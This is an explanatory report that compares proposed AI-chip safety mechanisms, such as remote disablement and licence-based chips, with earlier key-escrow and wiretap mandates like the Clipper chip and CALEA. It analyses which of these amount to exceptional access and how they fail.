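# Which mandated AI safety mechanisms amount to exceptional access

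## Key escrow, wiretap mandates and the case against exceptional access

Exceptional access is a built-in way for an outsider to get into a system, or act on it, without the operator's cooperation at that moment. The operator is whoever runs the system, such as a data centre running chips or a company serving an AI model to customers. An outsider is anyone other than the operator and its users, such as a government, a regulator, or a chip maker after the sale. The idea comes from a long dispute over encryption, in which police and intelligence agencies asked for a guaranteed way to read messages that only the sender and recipient could otherwise read. In its best-known form, key escrow, a third party holds a copy of a decryption key so that the state can read encrypted messages.

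The dispute has since spread to artificial intelligence. Proposals and laws on AI safety variously require chips that can be disabled remotely, chips that provide evidence of their location, a way for developers to shut down their models, metering of customers' computing use, watermarks in AI output, and company reports to regulators. Critics often call such mechanisms backdoors and compare them with the key-escrow schemes of the 1990s. The comparison fits some of them much better than others. It also doesn't settle whether a mechanism is good policy, since a state may have sound reasons for wanting exceptional access, and a mechanism that gives nobody access may still waste money.

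Two American systems from the 1990s serve as models of exceptional access. With the Clipper chip, an outsider held the key. Under the 1994 wiretap statute, the telephone company operates the wiretap capability, and the state orders the company to use it.

### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme in which a fairly cheap device, attached to an ordinary telephone, would scramble calls with a strong algorithm. Two databases would hold the keys that officials needed to unscramble the calls under a lawful wiretap. NIST, the federal standards agency, published its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) the next February. The standard defines a key escrow system as one that entrusts the two components of a key to two separate holders, who release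 them only to someone who has shown legal authority for the surveillance.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. In Clipper, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key for each call, called the session key, which both scrambled and unscrambled the call. Someone who tapped the line without this key would record only noise.

The government's way around that began at the factory. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, described the process from close by: Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. A secure facility gave every chip an identifier and a second secret number, the unit key, which stayed the same for the life of the chip and never encrypted a call itself. The facility then split the unit key into two components, chosen so that

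unit key = component 1 ⊕ component 2

where ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the unit key began 1011 and the first component 0110, the second began 1101. A person holding one randomly chosen component learns nothing about the key, because every possible key is compatible with it. One component went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department. These two were the escrow agents, and officers representing both had to be in the room whenever the facility programmed chips.

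At the start of a call, each chip sent the other a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The block contained the 80-bit session key, encrypted under the sending chip's unit key, along with the chip's 32-bit identifier and a 16-bit checksum against tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole block under a "family key" that every compatible chip shared. The field was sent for wiretappers to use. The receiving telephone did not need its contents, since it already had the session key and could not have extracted that key from the field anyway.

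To wiretap a call, an agency recorded the encrypted call together with its access field. A special decryption machine removed the outer layer with the family key and read the chip's identifier. The agency presented the identifier to both escrow agents, with certification of its legal authority, and a government attorney confirmed that the wiretap was genuine. Officers from each agent brought their component of the unit key to the agency on a disk. The machine combined the two components, used the resulting unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call. When the authorised period ended, the agency had to erase the unit key and send both agents a confirmation.

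*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts the 1994 discovery that the 16-bit checksum was short enough to defeat by trial and error. A rogue device could therefore send a false access field that the other chip would accept but no wiretapper could use.

Neither the owner nor the maker of the telephone took any part in this sequence. The agency still had to intercept the line, but once it had the recording, decryption depended only on the escrow agents and the agency. The unit key also gave access to every call the chip had encrypted, whichever session key the call used, so releasing two components for one investigation gave the agency the technical ability to decrypt all of that device's recorded traffic until somebody erased the key. Rules and divided duties were meant to prevent abuse of that power. Denning and Smid described these elaborate safeguards at length but said explicitly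 that they were not assessing how well the safeguards would work.

### The wiretap statute and Salt Typhoon

The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that, under a court order or other lawful authorisation, they can isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them. Carriers must also be able to provide information on who called whom and deliver the results to a place outside their own premises, all unobtrusively. The statute does not let police demand a particular design of equipment, and a carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information to undo it. Under Section 105, interception inside a carrier's switching premises may begin only with lawful authorisation and a deliberate act by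 one of the carrier's own officers or employees. Because the state cannot, under the statute, start such a tap without the carrier's cooperation at that moment, CALEA is not exceptional access by the strict definition. It does, however, oblige every carrier to maintain a standing wiretap capability, which someone other than the carrier or the state could gain access to.

In 2024 investigators found Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, inside American telephone networks. In a joint statement that MeriTalk dates to 13 November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied certain information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers obtained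 call audio and the content of texts from the people whose communications were compromised. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that the group had breached at least nine telecom firms and gained access to the systems that handle law enforcement's access requests.

There is less evidence that the wiretap systems let the intruders in. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment but that it was not necessarily their first way in at every victim. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper, was more critical when he testified before a House committee in April 2025. Georgetown University's *Georgetown’s Matt Blaze Testifies Before Congress on Major Cybersecurity Threat* summarises his testimony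 as a warning that laws like CALEA created critical vulnerabilities which foreign adversaries now exploit. In a passage that Muffett quotes, Blaze objected in particular to wiretap interfaces in every switch serving every customer, and asked that carriers keep them off by default and test them continually.

The networks had many other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA and then withheld for four years, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications. One was an old signalling protocol that the hackers used for some early reconnaissance, although two former officials said they did not get in that way.

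Salt Typhoon is weak evidence that a wiretap mandate gives intruders a way into a network. It is much better evidence that intruders already inside will look for the wiretap system, from which a foreign intelligence service can learn whom the Americans are watching. The joint statement describes copying but does not mention hackers starting wiretaps. This matters for section 105, because requiring an employee to start every tap does not protect the records of taps already running. The extent of the intrusion remained unclear well into the investigation, and The Record quoted a senior official who could not say with certainty that the hackers were out.

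A feature built for lawful interception can also be used for illegal surveillance. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in Greece, where somebody listened to the mobile phones of about 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. They used the lawful-intercept feature of an Ericsson switch at Vodafone Greece. The carrier had not bought the feature, which came with a software upgrade in 2003. Because the carrier had made no arrangements for interception, it lacked the auditing tools that would have shown the feature in use. The tapping came to light only when some text messages went astray, and the people behind it remain unknown.

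### "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys under doormats* has fifteen authors, including Blaze, and most of them had already studied key escrow together in 1997. They reconvened because the director of the FBI, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, were calling for guaranteed access to encrypted messages and devices. The paper takes a broad definition of "exceptional access" from a 1996 report of the US National Academy of Sciences, as access that was outside the intended bounds of the original transaction. This covers both wiretap features that a carrier runs and keys that an agency holds. The paper does not object to lawful surveillance as such. Comey had said that the FBI wanted a front door, with court orders and clear rules, and the paper's objections would apply even if officials were honest about that.

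The paper first objects that exceptional access forces engineers to abandon good practice, above all forward secrecy. Suppose a thief steals a messaging company's private key in June. In an older design, senders lock each message's key with the recipient's long-term public key, so the thief can use the matching private key to open every message that anyone has recorded. With forward secrecy, the two sides negotiate a new key for each exchange and delete it afterwards, and the long-term key serves only to prove identity. The thief can't use the stolen key to read messages from May, and can read later ones only by interfering with each exchange as it happens. Escrow undoes this protection because a copy of every message key has to survive, locked under an escrow key, for as long as the police might want it. Clipper's access field was such a copy. Abelson and colleagues conclude that all known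 methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy.

"Keys Under Doormats" also describes a problem with authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. Anyone given that key to read messages can also forge them. An agency that can read a company's payment instructions could write fake ones that look genuine, and so could anyone who stole the key from the agency.

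This part of the paper depends more than any other on secrets being at stake. If a mechanism can only stop a chip and reveals nothing about what the chip computed, stealing it exposes no old messages, so any damage would have to take another form.

Complexity is a more general worry. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in unforeseen ways, and a system's security depends far more on the details of its code than on the mathematics of its ciphers. The paper's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the software that about two-thirds of websites used to encrypt their traffic. A programmer had omitted an elementary check on the length of some data, and the error went unfixed for two years, leaving 17% of websites open to data theft. This happened in software that was under no access mandate. An access feature would add code that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to get right,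 and outsiders would find it hard to test because investigators use it in secret. The most direct evidence comes from telephony. When the National Security Agency examined switches built to meet government wiretap requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted. The paper does not give the number of switches or the severity of the problems.

The worry about complexity is weaker for a mandate that covers a few large companies, which is easier to implement carefully than one that covers everybody who writes software. In the paper's own comparison, telephone carriers use similar technology and are more likely to have the staff to manage new vulnerabilities, whereas mobile app makers are countless and often tiny. Even so, the Greek wiretapping case shows that easier implementation may not be enough.

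Someone must also keep the keys, and if one set of credentials opens everything, an attacker who obtains it has the same privilege as the police. The paper cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which numerous federal agencies lost sensitive personnel data at once because they all relied on one institution with insecure systems. It also cites a Google database of surveillance targets that Chinese agents broke into years before Salt Typhoon, presumably to learn which of their own people were being watched. Insiders can also misuse their access. At Telecom Italia, they appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists and politicians.

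Security engineers would normally keep such a valuable key offline or divide it among several holders. Abelson and colleagues argue that the demand for rapid access makes both impractical. Clipper's plans partly support this argument. In the interim system of 1994, escrow officers carried disks to the agency by hand, which was slow but hard to attack remotely. The final system would still have divided the key between two agents, but it was to send the components over a network, with the aim of allowing decryption within two hours of a valid request.

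The remaining objection concerns which governments get access, and has little to do with engineering. The paper asks whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China must give access to the Chinese police. German and French companies might buy a local system rather than one that lets the US government read their data. Using a separate key for each country of sale fails once someone travels with a phone, and travellers' phones are the ones likely to interest terrorism investigators. The paper describes jurisdiction as possibly the greatest obstacle. A technical improvement is unlikely to remove it, because governments would still have to agree on who may hold even a perfectly secure key.

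The paper measures none of these risks. Its authors complain more than once that they had no concrete proposal to analyse, and they argue from professional experience and past incidents. They also grant that some escrow works. Many companies keep spare keys to their employees' laptops, and a fraud investigator can serve a notice on a bank and get a suspect's files. They consider this tolerable within one company or one well-regulated industry under a single legal system, but say it does not scale across different technologies and governments. Their objection is therefore strongest where outsiders hold the key, where it opens many systems, and where those systems cross borders.

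The paper compares guaranteed access to a rule that somebody on the ground must be able to take control of any aeroplane. Such a rule would be welcome during a hijacking, but it would bring so much complexity, cost and danger that nobody takes the idea seriously. This may be a closer parallel for AI than the telephone tap, since several of the proposed mechanisms would stop or slow a system without reading anything in it.

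### Chips, firmware, weights and attestation

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Large models need thousands of these chips working together. Some AI companies own their chips, and others rent time on a cloud provider's chips. A chip's designer usually has no part in its daily use after the sale, so proposals to give the designer or a government continuing control over it have drawn comparisons with Clipper.

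Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and manages such things as its power and speed. The maker signs each version with a signing key, a secret number that only the maker should have. When the chip starts, it checks the signature using a matching public key that it holds, and normally refuses any firmware that fails the check. This protects the owner against tampering, but it also prevents the owner from freely rewriting the firmware. Anyone with the signing key can produce a version that the chip will accept, and needs only a way to deliver it. A thief who steals the signing key can therefore pass as the maker, but cannot use it to unlock old messages, as a stolen escrow key would allow. Abelson and colleagues mention that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies.

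Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Setting them through training is very expensive, but the resulting files can be copied like any others. Inference is the use of the trained model, in which chips combine a user's request with the weights to produce an answer. When a developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, customers can reach the model only by sending requests, and the developer can refuse a request, cut off a customer or stop the service. Once the developer publishes the weights, anybody with enough computing power can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

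Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity or state, which others can check. For instance, a bank that rents chips from a cloud provider may want proof that they are genuine and run approved firmware. The bank sends a random number to each chip. The chip returns that number with a description of its firmware, signed with a secret key that the maker placed inside it, and the bank verifies the signature against the maker's public records. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording of an earlier one. Attestation relies on the secret key staying in the chip, because someone who extracts it can produce valid statements for hardware that is somewhere else or running something different.

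## Four questions that identify exceptional access

Under Clipper, the police could decrypt a call once two escrow agents had released their parts of a key, whatever the telephone's owner did. Under CALEA, an employee of the telephone company has to start the wiretap. AI safety mechanisms differ from one another in the same way. They also differ in what they do, since some would stop a chip or report its location without reading anything. Four questions separate them:

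1. Who holds the capability?
2. Can they use it without an act by the operator?
3. What does it do: read content, change the system's behaviour, stop the system, or only report a fact?
4. Would it exist without the mandate?

An outsider has exceptional access if they can read content, change behaviour or stop the system without the operator having to act. This is true whether or not a law requires the capability. The question about the mandate helps measure how much risk the law adds. The four questions are this report's own synthesis of arguments from the encryption debate, not an established standard.

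### Answering the questions

A party holds a capability if it has what is needed to use it, such as a key, a password or access to a control panel. Several parties may hold a capability jointly, as Clipper's two escrow agents did. Both agents were outsiders, so dividing the key between them made abuse harder but gave the telephone's owner no say in when it was used.

Whether the operator has to act is judged at the moment the capability is used. Someone who bought a Clipper telephone accepted escrow once, at purchase, and had no say in any later wiretap. An outsider can also use a capability by withholding something the system needs to keep running. But an operator who obeys a court order under threat of a fine has still acted.

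That act is useful even when the law compels it, because the operator's staff can check the order, keep a record of it or challenge it in court. Levy and Robinson (2018), who were technical directors within GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argue in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that a person at the service provider should take part in every request, which would limit how widely the state could use its access. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) argue in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that if a government can recover a key without telling its owner, the person with the most reason to look out for misuse has no chance to notice it. These checks disappear if the operator's computers answer every request automatically, so an outsider who can get data that way is acting alone.

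A single capability may do several things. Someone who can replace a system's software can often make the new version read content, stop the system or report on it, so the power to change behaviour is potentially the widest. Content and facts can also be hard to separate. How long a chip has run is a fact, and the text a customer typed into a model is content, but a detailed enough log of facts can reveal much of what somebody was doing.

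The risk a mandate adds is the risk with the mandate minus the risk without it. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues objected that key recovery, their general term for escrow and similar schemes, creates a path to data "where one did not otherwise exist". But often a path already exists, and people disagree about how much the mandate would widen it.

Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, recounts a disagreement of this kind over a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Stefan Savage. Each phone would store its own unlocking key, and the police could recover it only after holding the phone for a set period and obtaining the manufacturer's cooperation. Savage compared the manufacturer's new responsibility with its existing job of guarding the key that signs software updates. The cryptographer Matthew Green replied that a manufacturer uses its update key far less often, perhaps once a month.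 Frequent police requests would also mean giving more employees access. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, pointed out that an unlocking key opens a phone immediately, while a stolen update key only gives the thief a chance to attack. One suggested remedy was to release unlocking keys no more often than updates, which Monteiro thinks would weaken the objection about frequency. An existing capability is therefore a reason to expect less added risk from a mandate, but the mandate may still change how often the capability is used and how many people can use it.

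Claims that businesses would want a capability even without a mandate need the same scrutiny. Officials in the 1990s promoted key recovery as something companies needed for their own data. Abelson and colleagues found little overlap between what companies needed and what the government wanted. A company may want to recover a stored file, but it hardly ever wants to recover the key to a telephone call, because if that key fails, the two ends can negotiate another. Companies also have little use for recovering keys in secret, and few would need a key within the two hours that the government wanted.

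### Which objections carry over

Security engineers commonly distinguish three things an attack can damage. Confidentiality means only the right people can read information. Integrity means nobody has tampered with the information or the system, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

The case against key escrow is mostly about confidentiality. A stolen escrow key exposes old messages. A key that can only stop machines does not raise this forward-secrecy problem. A thief could use it to halt the machines until somebody replaced it, but not to undo or read calculations they had already finished.

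Such a power can still do great damage everywhere at once. In March 2026 attackers remotely wiped tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, a medical technology company. Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, reported that the company's electronic ordering systems were still offline days later and that customers had to order through sales representatives. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the attackers appeared to have sent the wipe command through Microsoft Intune, a service that companies use to manage their own devices. If so, the attack involved no mandate or exceptional access, and a central power to disable machines can attract attackers even when the owner holds it. Wiping a machine is worse than stopping it because wiping can destroy past work, though it does not reveal that work.

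A power to change behaviour threatens integrity. The nearest parallel in the escrow debate is forgery, since anyone who holds the key to an authenticated message can write false ones. In 1997 Abelson and colleagues found no justification for giving a third party access to signature keys, even for law enforcement, because a thief could use them to impersonate people. A stolen signing key poses a similar danger to an AI chip.

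Mechanisms that only report a fact carry much less of the risk of exceptional access. The same 1997 paper discusses certification authorities, organisations that vouch for the identity of people who use encryption. Some governments wanted to tie them to key recovery. The paper calls the two "superficially similar" because both involve managing keys, but a certification authority never learns its users' secret keys. Someone who steals the authority's own key can forge certificates, which is serious, but stealing a recovery agent's key may make it possible to expose the secrets of every user.

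The problems of complexity, concentrated targets and jurisdiction arise even when a mechanism doesn't let anyone read data. A chip that obeys a remote stop command needs extra code to receive and check the command, and that code can contain mistakes. One credential that stops every chip is as tempting to a hostile state as one that opens every message, if the aim is sabotage. Foreign customers may be as unwilling to buy a product that the US government can switch off as one whose data it can read.

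The table sets out which objections apply to a capability that an outsider can use alone.

| Objection | Reads content | Changes behaviour | Stops the system | Reports a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of forward secrecy | Yes | Only if the change exposes keys or stored messages | No | No |
| Forgery | If the same key also authenticates messages | Yes | False stop commands only | False reports only |
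| Complexity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually less |
| Concentrated target | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for the facts collected |
| Jurisdiction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Over who may see the facts |

If the operator has to act, some of these problems remain in a different form. Attackers would target the operator's own control system, as Salt Typhoon targeted the telephone companies' wiretap systems, and the jurisdiction question would be whose orders the operator must obey.

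### Three cases outside AI

An escrowed key of the Clipper type meets all four criteria for exceptional access, so all of the objections to escrow apply to it. Outsiders hold the key, they need nothing from the telephone's owner to use it, and it decrypts the content of calls. Almost nobody would have built it without government pressure, since callers have no use for a spare key to a conversation that has ended.

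A search warrant served on a company gives a different result, although the police may end up reading the same kind of material. Suppose they want the emails that a suspect keeps with a cloud provider. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) explains that such providers often keep the decryption keys so that customers who lose a password can recover their data. The provider finds the emails and hands them over. This is not exceptional access, because the provider holds the capability, has to act, and would have had the keys anyway. Officers could also seize the provider's servers by force, but nobody built that route into the system.

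A warrant served on a provider can obtain only what the provider itself can access. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) describes how police lost this route to messages once companies let users alone hold the keys. A law requiring providers to keep copies of the keys would create a standing capability much like CALEA's. This would not be exceptional access by the strict definition, because the provider would still have to act, but the law would create the risk that comes with storing all those keys.

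A phone's remote-wipe feature is not exceptional access either when the owner uses it, because the owner is the phone's operator. This is true even if the law requires such a feature. California's *Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017) requires smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state to include a way to make them useless to a thief. The required lock is reversible, which makes it milder than a wipe, and the owner can opt out of it at any time.

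The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill. In a letter to the legislature, EFF (2014) argued that similar anti-theft measures already existed, on Apple's phones among others. CalWatchdog's *Cell kill-switch bill moves ahead* (2014) quotes the group's complaint that the bill was "not explicit about who can activate" the switch. The worry was reasonable, since wireless service had been shut off in 2011 during protests against BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. The enacted law still does not list who may send the command, but it subjects government requests to interrupt service with the lock to a statute that California passed after the BART shutdown. If the manufacturer's servers can lock a phone without the owner, the manufacturer has exceptional access to it, even though the owner's use of the same feature is harmless. The four questions therefore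 have to be asked about everyone who could use a mechanism, including people its designers did not have in mind.

### Rival definitions

A narrow definition would limit exceptional access to hidden access to content. The focus on content comes from *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of the 1996 National Academies report from which "Keys Under Doormats" took the term. There, the term refers to an authorised party who needs and can obtain the plaintext (the unscrambled content). The secrecy requirement comes from Abelson and colleagues, who in 1997 listed covert access to plaintext as an essential element of the systems they criticised, along with a sensitive key that somebody must protect for a long time.

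The narrow definition fits Clipper well and keeps the term close to the harms with the most evidence. But under it, a foreign government that could switch off a hospital's computers without reading their data would not count as having access. "Hidden" is also ambiguous, because the White House announced Clipper publicly and only the individual wiretaps were secret. The 1996 chapter is too inclusive in another respect, because it counts employers who open an employee's encrypted files and even users who recover a forgotten key, neither of whom is an outsider.

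Defining exceptional access as any function that the law requires and the owner does not control would include too much. A taxi driver may be legally required to carry a sealed meter, but nobody can use the meter to drive the taxi. The definition would also miss capabilities that an outsider keeps voluntarily. If a chip maker secretly retained a command that could disable the chips it had sold, its customers would be exposed even though no law required the command. The argument for this broad definition is that once every manufacturer has installed a function, a government can demand a new use for it with little further effort. EFF goes further and says that it almost always opposes bills that mandate a particular technology, including the phone lock that owners were supposed to control.

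Other writers treat the operator's role differently. "Keys Under Doormats", by Abelson and colleagues, uses the term "exceptional access" broadly, regardless of the operator's role. Levy and Robinson define it as targeted government access to a user's data with the service provider's assistance, which is almost the reverse of the definition used here. In one of their examples, a provider silently adds a police officer to an encrypted group chat, and the officer can read messages from then on. The provider would hold this capability and would have to use it on the government's behalf. Much of the capability already exists because the provider usually controls who is in a chat, but the provider would also have to suppress the notice that tells members about a newcomer.

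By the four questions, this is closer to a CALEA wiretap than to Clipper, but users may have just as much reason to object to it. Levy and Robinson say that exceptional access should not fundamentally change the trust between a provider and its users, and a provider comes close to changing it that much when it hides a participant from them.

### Why the label does not settle the policy

To call a mechanism exceptional access is to claim that an outsider has power over a system. Whether that power does more good than harm is a separate question. In 2018 the National Academies concluded that adding exceptional access to encryption necessarily weakens security to some degree, and that leaving it out necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. How much depends on the design and on the crimes involved. Only one of the eight questions they recommend asking about a proposal is mainly about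 security. The others cover effectiveness, civil liberties, cost, oversight and other matters, and the Academies warn that much of the evidence needed to answer them is missing.

Some people who know the dangers well would still accept some access. Levy and Robinson want legal authorisation, public transparency and an admission that investigators will sometimes fail, but they call government-controlled global key escrow "catastrophically dumb". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Princeton University convened a working group that included Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, and Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats". The group advised against any policy change giving access to encrypted messages in transit, because keeping the keys to those messages would break forward secrecy and create a massive target. It was more open to discussing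 access to data stored on mobile phones.

The design that the group thought most worth discussing keeps a spare key on the phone and lets investigators reach it only when they physically have the phone. This would still be exceptional access, because a suspect could not keep the police out by refusing to give a password. But a thief who learned the method could use it only on phones in their possession, not on millions at once. The group did not conclude that any existing proposal was viable, and its members disagreed about whether the law should ever require one.

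Requiring physical possession of a device does not protect a badly designed scheme. Monteiro describes one by the software developer Ray Ozzie, in which the police would read a code from a seized phone's screen and obtain a matching unlocking key from the manufacturer. When Ozzie presented it, the cryptographer Eran Tromer immediately saw that a criminal who had stolen someone's phone could let the police seize a fake one that displayed the stolen phone's code. When the police typed the unlocking key into the fake, it would send the key to the criminal.

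When accused of putting privacy before security, opponents of exceptional access often reply that security is at stake on both sides, because weak encryption helps criminals and foreign spies as well as the police. Monteiro considers this argument important and persuasive but not sufficient. Cryptographers are trying to design access schemes with strong safeguards, and if they succeeded, anyone who had objected only on security grounds would have no objection left.

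Monteiro illustrates the problem with an imaginary law that would require every phone to store a recoverable key, as Savage proposed, and would also forbid the police to buy hacking tools. Such tools carry risks too. In 2017 somebody took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite, which sells phone-unlocking equipment to police. Without police money, the market for secret software flaws might shrink, more flaws might get fixed, and phones might become safer overall. If privacy were only a form of security, this law would then count as an expansion of privacy, even though it would give the state a way into every phone. Monteiro does not claim that the law would make phones safer overall, and doubts that anyone could calculate the net effect rigorously. Monteiro also says that a fuller account of privacy is missing, but does not supply one. The four questions have the same limitation, because they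 come mainly from the security critique. They identify who gains power over a system and what could go wrong with it, but even a flawless mechanism could give a government more power than it should have.

Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for images of child sexual abuse supports Monteiro's point. Apple would have scanned photos bound for its cloud storage on people's own devices, and its staff would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Several of the people who wrote "Keys Under Doormats" listed many technical weaknesses in a critique of the plan. According to Monteiro, they never claimed that the system was less secure than scanning the same photos on Apple's servers, as other companies already did on theirs. Their most fundamental objection was to searching everyone's private data all the time, without a warrant or any suspicion, and it would apply equally to a scanner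 with no security flaws.

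## Remote disablement and operating licences for AI chips

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance. It is the clearest case of exceptional access among the AI safety mechanisms, even though it involves reading no data, because an outsider can make a chip useless whatever its operator wants. Engineers could build it as a command design, in which a chip runs until an outsider orders it to stop, or as a licence design, in which a chip runs only while an outsider keeps renewing its permission. The choice determines what a thief can do with a stolen key and what happens to lawful chips when the network fails.

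### Commands and licences

In a command design, a chip keeps running unless it receives a signed order to stop. The design relies on signatures, as firmware does. An authority, perhaps a regulator or the chip's maker, holds the signing key, and each chip holds the matching public key. To stop a chip, the authority signs an order that names the chip and has its own serial number, so that nobody can reuse the order, and sends it over the network. The chip verifies the signature and stops.

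Smart electricity meters are a precedent for remote disablement. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, discussed a plan to replace Britain's 47 million meters with ones that energy companies could turn off remotely. The companies wanted to move customers who didn't pay onto prepayment tariffs without having to get court orders. The post warned that Britain's enemies might use the same feature to cut off the country's electricity.

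Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown location. A smuggled chip may well be all three, so the main proposals for AI chips use licences instead of stop orders.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on each data-centre chip so that the chip would run only with a current licence key, much as some software needs a current product key. The US Commerce Department had recently asked for technical ways to limit the training of dangerous models on exported chips. Under the CNAS proposal, the chip's maker or a regulator would renew the key periodically. Either could refuse renewal if the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or would not take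 part in a legally required check. Ten days later, RAND, a research organisation, published a similar scheme called "offline licensing". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an expired licence in RAND's scheme would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance.

Petrie's 2025 paper describes a licence design in which renewal works as follows:

1. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
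2. If the authority approves, it signs the nonce with its secret key. The result is a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The owner returns the licence to the chip, which verifies the signature.
4. The chip adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, and subtracts from the allowance as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

The nonce prevents an owner from reloading last month's licence. The authority can disable a chip by not signing a new licence, so it never has to send an order to stop.

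A simpler version could reach existing chips as a firmware update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence that contains a chip's identity, a serial number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip records each licence's serial number and rejects any licence that repeats one. If it has no secure memory for that record, it can instead send a random number to be signed. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, just under a week's use on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months, and that chips with common security features could support the scheme within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes licences that expire after a set amount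 of computational work.

### A chip with thousands of switches

The embedded design of 2025 replaces the single check in firmware with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block generates nonces, verifies licences and keeps an allowance of its own. It also performs a small operation that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to overcome most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

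The blocks would take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one the authority has already signed, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and a new licence for every block twice a day for five years. That makes about 3.7 trillion licences and a chance of roughly 1 in 10²⁶. The paper gives 36 trillion and 1 in 10²⁵, apparently because of a multiplication error, but the risk is negligible either way.

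In the main version of this design, each block stores only the authority's public key, so the chip contains no licensing secret for a thief to extract. The authority's private key is secret, but unlike Clipper's escrowed keys, it does not decrypt any data.

The paper lists several limits. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and adding thousands of blocks could complicate a chip's layout. Outsiders could trust the system only after a detailed investigation of how its makers designed it, built it and installed its keys. Each round of nonces would send about 10 kilobytes out of the chip, which may worry operators of data centres that deliberately have no outside connection, since a channel for random numbers might also carry stolen data.

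A faulty block could also stop a licensed chip from running. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of such a fault, about one chip in a hundred would contain a faulty block. Petrie expects chipmakers to control this risk with the techniques they already use for other components. Petrie does not say how an authority should decide whom to license, although most of the political argument is about that question.

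### How the two designs fail

| Event | Command design | Licence design |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the signing key | The thief can stop every chip that accepts the key and that an order can reach | The thief can license forbidden chips, but cannot use the key to stop lawful ones |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop any chip | Every chip stops when its allowance runs out, and stays stopped |
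| The network fails | Stop orders do not arrive, and chips keep running | Chips stop when their allowances run out |
| The authority does nothing | Chips keep running | Chips stop when their allowances run out |

The greatest danger to a hospital or bank that runs lawful chips is a stolen command key, which could be used to disable them. The wiping of Stryker's devices was apparently a failure of this kind. A thief with a licence key could only keep machines running, which would mainly undermine the policy, because smuggled chips would work as well as legal ones. This theft could also be hard to repair, because Petrie's embedded design fixes the public key permanently in the circuit, so those chips would always accept signatures made with the stolen key. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage. The firmware version stores the public key where a later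 update could replace it.

Someone who wanted to halt lawful chips under a licence scheme would attack the authority or its connections. To guard against this, Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. If normal communications failed, nonces and licences could travel by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device.

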